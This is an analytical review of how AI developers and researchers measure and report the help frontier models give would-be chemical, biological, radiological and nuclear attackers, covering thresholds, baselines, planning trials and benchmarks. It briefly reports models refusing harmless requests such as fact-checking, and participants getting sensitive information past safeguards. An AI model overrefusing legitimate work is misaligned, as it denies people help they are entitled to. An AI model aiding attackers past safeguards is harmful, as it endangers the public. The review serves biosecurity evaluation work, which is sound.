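# Measuring and Reporting How Much AI Models Help Malicious Actors

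## What uplift is and why both measuring and reporting it carry risk

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve by using an AI model, compared with a stated baseline. Researchers who test frontier models (the most capable AI models of their day) want to know how much uplift those models would give a malicious actor, such as someone trying to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Much of this work concerns chemical and biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) saw more agreement in this field than in many others about which AI abilities would be dangerous.

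People already use AI models in suspicious ways. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists who used them in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Such use alone is not evidence of uplift, since the scientists might have got just as far with a library and a search engine.

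### A difference between two conditions

The baseline is whatever the comparison group may use: the internet alone, an older model, or a model that anyone can download for free. McCaslin and colleagues adopt a definition in the same spirit, under which an uplift study measures how access to a model changes human performance "relative to status quo tools". If *p*(model) is the share of people who succeed at a task with the model, and *p*(baseline) the share who succeed without it, then

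uplift = *p*(model) − *p*(baseline).

If 30 of 100 people complete a task with a model's help and 26 of 100 complete it with a search engine, the model's uplift is four percentage points, even though it had a part in 30 successes. If the comparison group also had last year's model and 29 of them succeeded, the uplift would fall to one point, though the new model hadn't changed. Researchers can also measure uplift as the difference in grades or hours spent.

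A model can therefore answer a dangerous question and provide no uplift. The answer may be in a textbook, in which case the comparison group finds it too. Or the question may concern a step that was never the obstacle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards) describes weapons production as "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure" and full of bottlenecks. Someone who gets past one bottleneck with the model's help may still fail at the next and end up with no weapon. Some bottlenecks require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. The answer may also be wrong in a way the user cannot see. When Anthropic tested the successor model, Mythos 5.1, it found that the model tended to make mistakes that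 only someone with considerable expertise would catch, so a novice would miss them.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that a model gives little uplift because it never answers questions that look dangerous. Such a model might still help a great deal by explaining why an ordinary laboratory procedure failed or by cutting weeks of reading to an afternoon.

Uplift therefore depends on the person as well as the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a trial with human participants measures both the most the model can do and how well people use it at once. In its chemical tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model gave more help to users with more expertise. So a single figure for a model's uplift means little without a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources.

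### Four kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Evaluators can run it on every new model and compare the score with that of human experts on the same questions. No one uses the model's help to carry out a task in a benchmark, so the score measures only the model's own performance, and readers have to infer the uplift.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model across the stages of a weapons project and rate how much it helped. They can notice strengths and failures that no question set covers. But these exercises usually lack a comparison group, and the ratings depend a good deal on the rater. Of the chemists who examined Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third scored it zero.

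An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have only the baseline tools. Ideally, researchers assign participants at random, so that apart from chance the groups differ only in their access to the model. In a planning trial, participants write a plan or protocol but don't carry it out, and experts grade what they wrote. This can test whether the model improves what people know and how they organise it, but not whether they could do the physical work.

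In a laboratory trial, participants carry out physical procedures on a harmless stand-in task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. Of the four methods, it most closely resembles the event that evaluators worry about, and it takes the longest. METR notes that rigorous trials can run for many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

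### How results lead to safeguards

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. They can greatly change what the same model offers. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with a beneficial purpose can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

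Safeguards can also block legitimate research, because harmful and legitimate requests often look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated actors can exploit this resemblance by passing off dangerous work as ordinary research, and a filter strict enough to stop them will also turn away some honest researchers. Developers therefore save their strictest measures for models that seem to need them. Several have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards.

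Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company's system cards label these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons of a known kind that have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

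CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing them. With the model, a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, as it would otherwise have to. Anthropic adds in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes, that the specialists might number in the hundreds, and that the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline for comparison is, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

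That last footnote sets 2023 as the baseline for CB-2, so a new model might cross the threshold even if it offers a team little more than its predecessor did. The wording of CB-1 sets no baseline, so two careful readers could look at the same trial result and disagree about whether the help was significant.

Anthropic plans to apply at least its ASL-3 protections to a model at CB-1. These include classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful requests), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways past the safeguards, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For CB-2, it plans protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and it commits to identifying the most worrying routes to harm and advising policymakers on how to detect them early.

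Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows that evidence can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passed CB-1, and treated it as if it had. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 because it was weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

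That is a lot of uplift, but it did not amount to CB-2 because the threshold covers substituting for scarce experts, not making existing experts faster. Anthropic had revised this threshold in May 2026, by its own account to track the threat better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new version was narrower because it considered only substitution and left out other ways a model could help. That seems to be a correct reading of the text, but the narrowing had less practical effect than one might expect, because Anthropic put new biology restrictions on the public version of the model anyway and kept them for the next version, which it also placed below CB-2. When Mythos 5.2 also fell short of the threshold in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but asked what result would have reversed it.

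Crossing a threshold also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will hold. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

### When low scores ran out

For some years, developers could often use benchmarks to help rule out serious danger. A model that did worse than experts on questions about laboratory biology was unlikely to be able to stand in for one. But a high score never proved that a model was dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than correct answers.

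In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, and models went on to surpass experts on most biology benchmarks. Developers could no longer point to low scores, which had been the easiest way to show that a model was safe. But high scores did not prove that a model was dangerous. A laboratory trial with 153 novices that same year found that AI had no significant effect on success across the trial's core tasks. To find out more, evaluators had to study people using the models, and such studies are harder to run safely and harder to write up.

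### The danger in measuring and the danger in reporting

The most realistic test of whether a model helps people build a weapon would be to give them the model and have them try. If they succeeded, the experiment would produce a weapon and participants who knew how to make another. Evaluators therefore use harmless stand-in tasks or stop at a written plan, which makes the test less realistic. A stand-in task may lack the step at which a real attempt would fail, and a plan that experts grade highly may not work in a laboratory.

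Even these milder studies carry some risk. To see what a model can do, evaluators often test a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, as Anthropic did for its red-teaming and uplift trials, so participants use a more dangerous tool than the public gets. The plans they write must also be kept secure. METR expects studies of greater threats, such as expert teams working on novel designs, to be much harder than studies of novices, partly because expert teams are harder to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define, and the subject needs closer oversight.

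Reporting uplift carries its own risk because the details readers need to judge a study would also show attackers what worked. These details include what the participants attempted, where the model's advice made the difference and how the researchers got the model to perform well.

Reporting uplift can create two kinds of hazard. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, a report might reproduce a correct piece of advice that got a participant past a difficult step. An attention hazard is a risk that arises from pointing people towards a dangerous possibility, even without technical detail. If a report states only that a model was unusually helpful with one class of weapon, a reader who had never considered that class would now know where to start. Editors can remove much of the information hazard by cutting protocols from a report. The attention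 hazard is harder to remove because it can lie in the main finding.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in its proposal *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on these evaluations may increase "the very risks they seek to better understand". The Forum also recognizes that openness lets other researchers replicate a study and compare methods, and gives the public grounds to trust the result. Those grounds are particularly important when a company is assessing its own product. McCaslin and colleagues found that many system cards give too little detail about how the developer ran its tests and how the results shaped its conclusions, which limits how far outsiders can believe them.

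How much evaluators should publish remains unsettled. Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum disagreed, for example, on whether to publish the techniques that evaluators use to strengthen a model for a test. Some of them want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less sensitive information to reveal and outsiders need the detail to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk, which would leave the public with the least evidence about the models that worry evaluators most.

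## Setting the question: which actor, which task, compared with what

The designers of an uplift trial set most of the question it can answer before they recruit anyone. They decide who counts as a plausible attacker, which part of an attack to cover, what the comparison group may use, and how large a difference will count as material. Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights were unusually explicit about these choices in a planning trial they published in July 2026, which makes their trial a good example of how each choice affects the result.

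*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 527 people planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some participants used a pre-release frontier model and others used an ordinary search engine. Experts then graded the plans.

### Who took part and what they planned

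Amazon's safety framework focuses on people who are not subject-matter experts. Gupta and colleagues applied this criterion by setting minimum and maximum levels of education for participants in their trial. For the chemical, biological and radiological parts, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant subject. They could be studying for a degree in the field but could not already have one. The nuclear part had no minimum and admitted people with up to two courses in nuclear science.

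The researchers left out people with no training because they thought such people could not act on a model's guidance. They left out more skilled people because the question in safety frameworks is whether a model newly enables those who could not otherwise pose a threat. Given that question, leaving them out is reasonable. The researchers also argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect by mixing existing ability with the model's help. This doesn't follow, because experts in the comparison group would have the same ability, so it would cancel out of the difference. If anything, experts might show less uplift, because they have less room to improve.

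Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes users such as recent biology graduates, but the ceiling excludes them from the biological part of the Amazon trial as too qualified. A finding of no uplift in that part could not show that a model is below CB-1.

The researchers also narrowed the task by assigning every participant a weapon, a target and a profile of the attacker, so the trial did not measure whether the model helps people choose a weapon or a target. Participants planned the rest, from obtaining materials to delivering the weapon and evading defences. In three of the four scenarios, the attacker worked alone with $7,500. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 had to acquire material for a weapon and move it across a border, so that result does not show whether the model helps people build a bomb.

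Outside the nuclear scenario, Amazon required the attacks to aim for at least 100 casualties. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dying or being gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model might help with an attack that meets Amazon's threshold but falls far short of OpenAI's, so a result under one definition doesn't apply to the other.

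### Creating a plan and improving one

Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. On the first day, which lasted six hours, the treatment group planned with the model, while the control and crossover groups planned without it. Only the crossover group came back, for four hours, to revise their plans with the model.

With these groups, Gupta and colleagues measured two kinds of help. Generative uplift is the gain from having the model while creating a plan from scratch. They estimated it by comparing the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans of everyone who lacked the model. Revisionist uplift is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan. They estimated it by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with the same people's first drafts. Real attackers might come to a model with nothing or with a half-finished plan, and a model that helps in one case may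 not help in the other. In at least one domain, the two measures changed significantly in opposite directions.

The weakness of the revisionist comparison is that no group revised a plan with the search engine alone. Four more hours and a second look would probably improve many plans anyway, and all of that improvement would be wrongly counted as the model's effect. A fourth group that revised its plans using only the search engine would have fixed this. The generative comparison doesn't have this problem, because everyone in it had the same six hours.

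### Grades, tests and results

At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist and criminal operations graded each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If two scores were far apart, another expert graded the plan. The technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage, and both kinds of expert estimated its chance of success. They judged each stage as if all earlier stages had succeeded, so a plan with a hopeless production stage could still score well on deployment. Both kinds of expert then estimated the probability that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and cause mass casualties.

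To count as material, a difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when many measures are tested. The significance tests were Wilcoxon tests, which compare the ranks of the scores and so limit the influence of extreme ones. The difference also had to be at least a tenth of the measure's range, which is one point on the 11-point scales for accuracy and completeness, or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability. The model had to meet both requirements for both generative and revisionist uplift on at least one measure.

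Only the radiological domain passed. The table gives the verdicts and some supporting figures for the work participants did with the model. In the last two columns, the figure in brackets is the level at which the researchers considered the plans reliable enough to be worrying.

| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
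|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The chemical result illustrates how a model can give expert answers without giving much uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of cases, about the same as in the radiological domain. Yet the chemical plans were no better on technical measures than those people made with a search engine, and the model's help in revising the operational side only approached the threshold.

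Gupta and colleagues took the bracketed figures in the last two columns from the historical record. Of 387 known chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, about 55% led to its use, compared with 7% of 42 radiological plots. Radiological plans with an estimated 23% chance of delivery were therefore well above the radiological threshold but would have fallen below the chemical one. These columns also measure only the quality of plans that people wrote with the model, and some plans from the search-engine groups might have met the same thresholds.

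The researchers applied the same rule for uplift in every domain, so the uplift verdict does not depend on the historical bars. They attribute the radiological result mainly to generative uplift on technical measures. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and a repeat test found no uplift above the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that all these probabilities are experts' projections about plans that no one tried.

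### Novices or experts

Amazon took a side in a dispute about which attackers evaluators should study when it set a ceiling on expertise. Some people think novices matter most because there are so many of them. Suppose that 100,000 people in a country of 100 million have advanced training in biology, and that one person in a million, trained or not, would attempt mass murder if they could. The country would have, on average, about 100 untrained would-be attackers and 0.1 trained ones. A model would add as many expected successful attacks by helping the trained group as by helping the untrained group only if it raised a trained attacker's chance of success by about 1,000 times as many percentage points as an untrained attacker's.

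People who worry more about experts can answer that a gap of that size is possible. If novices cannot do the laboratory work, better advice may add almost nothing to their chances of success, while a trained person may be stuck on a single procedure that the model can explain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university-level training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, provides some indirect evidence for this. Novices with models did far better than novices without them, but often worse than the models alone, so they were not getting everything the models could offer.

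The assumption that trained and untrained people are equally likely to attack is also questionable. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with scientific training, and the FBI attributed the letter attacks that killed five people in the United States in 2001 to an army biodefence researcher. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that a threat model should include experts.

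The stronger argument for studying experts is that they may be able to use a new ability before novices can. If so, by the time a trial with novices detects uplift, experts may have had dangerous help for several generations of models. A null result with novices is therefore weak reassurance about everyone else. This doesn't refute the argument from numbers, which is about how much harm a model could do once novices can use it.

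Company thresholds often don't specify which group to test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a threshold for automated attacks on well-defended targets that leaves open whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. It warns that evaluations may underestimate the risk if they don't account for experts. Definitions of "novice" also vary. Amazon required a college course, while *LLM Novice Uplift* took people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, which might include some who had learned a good deal from books.

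Trials with experts are feasible. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early planning trial, had 100 participants, including 50 biologists with PhDs. But experts differ so much from one another that two small groups may be unequal from the start. One remedy is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, with a random half using the model first. Each expert then serves as their own comparison, and any benefit from practice affects both conditions equally. Amazon's crossover group lacked this balance because everyone in it began without the model.

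### Compared with the internet or with other models

Amazon's comparison group had a search engine, so the trial measured the total help that the model added to public tools. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other baselines that evaluators could choose, such as human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Developers often speak of marginal risk, which is the increase in risk relative to whichever baseline they have picked, so the term can mean quite different things. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use.

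Evaluators have good reason to compare a new model with existing ones. If attackers can already download a model that helps them just as much, withholding another protects hardly anyone and deprives honest users of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to models with downloadable weights, though it adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with these baselines. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a baseline fixed in, say, 2023 could hold back a careful developer while competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

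Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large cumulative gain. Suppose that 2% of people succeed at some task with the internet alone, and that four successive models raise this to 5%, 8%, 11% and 14%. A developer that treats a gain of five percentage points as material would find no material gain at any step, because each model adds only three points. Compared with the internet alone, however, the second model adds six points and the fourth adds 12. The Frontier Model Forum calls this accumulation "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* also describes how each model may look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

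The choice of comparison affects company policies. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including Amazon and Anthropic, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. A company using this comparison might lower its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework allowed this only if the company confirmed that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, publicly disclosed what it was doing and stayed more protective than the rival.

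Confirming that is hard, both because a company may know little about a rival's safeguards and because equally capable models aren't always interchangeable for an attacker. Williams and colleagues say they are interchangeable only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely because models have complementary strengths.

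A forum post called *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the idea of marginal risk. It compares an AI developer to a badly secured pathogen laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and whose owners consider only how much they add to the danger from others. The comparison works well for accidents, because adding a second such laboratory would raise the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99% if the risks are independent. It works less well for misuse, because an attacker who already has one model may gain little from another that is no better. Much of the disagreement about marginal risk seems to come from treating accidents and misuse alike.

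For misuse, researchers should know both how much a new model helps in total and how much it adds to the help freely available models already give. A trial can measure both if it has three groups. The first would use only the internet, the second would use the internet and the best freely available model, and the third would use the internet and the new model. This takes more participants, but researchers don't have to choose a single baseline that makes the result look better or worse.

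### What the Beam trial can support

In November 2026, Reflection reported a trial that had only the two groups with models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological-weapons risk of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, as "Limited", which means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. As part of the evidence, Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

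Twenty people without a scientific or technical education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted indicators that Nemesys Insights and outside specialists helped develop.

Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi K3 users. The mean score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and treats it as one piece of evidence among several. Even so, it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

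The trial cannot support that. It had no group without a model, so it gives no estimate of what either model added. In a large trial, nearly everyone failing would have been enough to show that uplift was small, because uplift can't be larger than the success rate with the model. But when none of ten people gets a high score, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With Kimi K3, one person in ten scored 56, which is compatible with a true rate of 40%.

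That one participant, whom the report calls an "outlier", also deserves more attention. The score might reflect luck, unusual prior knowledge or real help from the model, and a comparison group would have made it easier to tell. The median score of zero is not very reassuring, because an attack needs only one capable person. Most of the participants would also probably have failed to meet Amazon's minimum entry requirement, which Amazon set because it thought people without training could not use a model's advice. Recruiting such people makes scores of zero likely whatever the model can do.

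The data better support a narrower claim, that Beam showed no sign of helping more than Kimi K3. This claim is closer to what the "Limited" rating requires, but the evidence for it is also thin. With ten people in each group, even if nobody in one group had succeeded, at least five in the other would have had to succeed for a standard exact test to find a significant difference.

Beam's lower score may also have come from refusals. Beam refused 64.6% of the requests on a benchmark of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. But the two models scored almost the same on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, with 61% for Beam and 60% for Kimi K3. People who download an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, so a lower score that depends on refusals might not last after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says more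 generally that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model could cause later.

### Ratios and differences

The mean score of the Kimi K3 users was more than 16 times that of the Beam users, but both means were close to zero and one person accounted for most of the difference. Ratios can mislead in larger trials too, because they leave out the baseline success rate.

A risk ratio divides the success rate with the model by the success rate without it:

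risk ratio = *p*(model) ÷ *p*(baseline).

The absolute difference subtracts one from the other, as in the earlier definition of uplift. Suppose a model doubles people's chances of success at two tasks, one very hard and one moderately hard.

| Task | Without the model | With the model | Risk ratio | Absolute difference | Extra successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 points | 10 |
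| Moderately hard | 10% | 20% | 2 | 10 points | 1,000 |

Suppose a model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% on a very hard task, and from 10% to 20% on an easier one. It doubles the chance of success on both, but for the same number of attempts it produces 100 times as many extra successes on the easier task. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating changes in risk in absolute terms for this reason, and notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The very hard task is also nearly impossible to study directly. If 100 people attempt it with the model and 100 without, there is about a 74% chance that nobody in either group succeeds.

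Evaluators therefore tend to get their ratios from easier tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with the internet alone. For physical work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and Kleinman, 2026) estimates a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical laboratory task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only 5.2% of the people with models in that trial completed the whole workflow. To apply either ratio to a real attack, an evaluator has to assume that the ratio stays the same as the task gets harder and guess the success rate without a model.

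An absolute difference can look deceptively small, too. The expected extra harm depends on three things:

extra harm = number of attempts × absolute difference × harm per success.

If 1,000 people a year attempted the very hard task, the extra 0.1 points would mean one more success a year, which would be terrible if each success killed thousands. If ten people a year attempted it, it would mean one more success a century.

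This affects where to set the threshold for material uplift. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a substantial increase as "something greater than detectable", but what researchers can detect depends on how many people they recruit. With 20 participants they can miss a large effect, and with 20,000 they can detect a trivial one. Amazon avoided this problem by also requiring the effect to be at least a tenth of the range of each measure.

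For rare outcomes, that minimum is too high. Technical experts gave the biological plans that people wrote with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the plans written without the model had no chance, the difference would be only 2.6 percentage points, short of the required 10. The biological domain could still have crossed the threshold on another measure, such as accuracy. But judged only by these experts' mass-casualty estimates, a 26-fold increase, from 0.1% to 2.6%, would have counted as no material uplift.

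## Choosing a method: benchmarks, planning trials and laboratory trials

Planning trials like Amazon's are slower than benchmarks but faster than laboratory trials. Speed matters because a model keeps changing while people test it. Anthropic ran automated tests on several versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Trials with people took longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version and used the automated tests to check that the final version had similar abilities.

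With any of these methods, evaluators have to infer the risk from something else they measured. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating a safety evaluation like any laboratory experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims that supports. A result can be valid and still not support the broader claim people want to draw from it. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduces a review of the field that is mostly about the gap between what evaluators measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

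### What a benchmark score shows

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Its developer, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, wanted practical questions whose answers people could not find on the internet. Many require tacit knowledge, or at least the part of it that experts can put into words. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material. In the 279-question version that Reflection describes, 172 questions need an image, so Reflection's text-only test of Beam covered fewer than half of the questions.

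Each question usually has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any help except AI models and colleagues.

This strict marking partly addresses one of Batalis's worries, that a good multiple-choice score may show recognition rather than knowledge. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick it from a list of four cities. VCT makes picking much harder, but test-takers still choose from supplied statements. Someone whose experiment has just failed has no such list of possible explanations.

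Models passed the virologists' average on VCT some time ago. Anthropic reported 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 47.7% for Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview reached 57.4%. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies and found that models were close to the maximum on most public benchmarks, but not on VCT. A month earlier, Anthropic had called VCT saturated. Both descriptions were reasonable, because models were far from 100% but had passed the expert average, which was Anthropic's threshold. Evaluators could still use VCT to track improvement, but no longer to help rule out danger.

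Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than the other common benchmarks. In one part of LAB-Bench, for example, models must find errors that the test's writers inserted into published protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol. Batalis adds that finding a planted error isn't direct evidence that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed.

The companies nonetheless relied heavily on benchmarks, which in mid-2025 made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg consider high benchmark scores ambiguous.

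Even a low score is reassuring only if the testers made a good effort to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Otherwise, a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. In one virology task, two of four models refused most or all of the questions, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. Models can also refuse requests that aren't dangerous. When Turner asked AI models to check the facts in the review, nearly every one refused at some point.

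Tight limits on time and tokens, the small units of text that models process, can also hide what a model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, specialists had two to three hours to analyse and design RNA sequences, while the model had two hours of tool use and up to a million tokens. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the specialists had two to ten times as many resources as Mythos 5.1. If so, the comparison may have made the model look weaker than it was.

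### Novices with models, and models alone

A benchmark of this kind tests a model without a human user. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues instead had 57 novices work on eight sets of biology tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet.

Ten of the novices, mostly from non-scientific fields such as English and film, worked through six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers assigned each of them at random to one condition, and most did a single, longer task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest virology task. People in the model condition could use several leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through,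 Claude Opus 4.

With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95. When a model helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the success rates, which here is about 3.5, still a large effect.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three question sets with expert scores. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had at most 30, so these results don't quite show that a model turns a novice into an expert, even at answering questions.

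The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%.

Some of that gap comes from hindsight, since the novices could not know which model would do best. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, almost exactly the average model's score. How people used the models probably mattered too. About 83% of participants tried to verify what the models told them, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking an answer is usually sensible, but people who can't judge it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

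More practised users might therefore get more from the same model. But the model's own score can overstate what users achieve with it. On LAB-Bench, the model scored 60% alone, while novices using it scored 42%. Copying from the model also works only when the task ends with an answer, and in a laboratory the user still has to carry out the advice.

The novices clearly beat the models on one set, Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of very hard questions. They scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model alone. However, a few participants had found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

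The study provides weaker evidence than the hundreds of answers suggest, because the same ten people supplied all the results on the six written sets. On the longest virology task, for which the researchers assigned people at random, the models gave no measurable advantage. People scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, leaving the models less to contribute. They had also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version.

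Batalis's questions are also useful for the study's finding on safeguards. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But the researchers had analysed participants' written comments and found signs of difficulty from the other 10.4%. The 89.6% therefore includes anyone who didn't mention difficulty, which is different from reporting that they had little.

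### Planning trials from 2024 to 2026

Carrying out an attack takes more than answering quiz questions, so other researchers have asked people to write attack plans. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published an early trial of this kind in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). They found no significant difference between plans made with a model and those made with the internet alone. But participants used models with ordinary safeguards and ran into refusals, so the result is limited evidence of what the models could have done without safeguards.

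OpenAI's trial with biologists and students, from the same year, used a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. The biologists gained 0.88 points from the model on a ten-point accuracy scale, and the students gained 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Such trials were still rare in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with reporting one. That count evidently left out work on older models, including OpenAI's.

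In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, while people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every participant still made critical errors.

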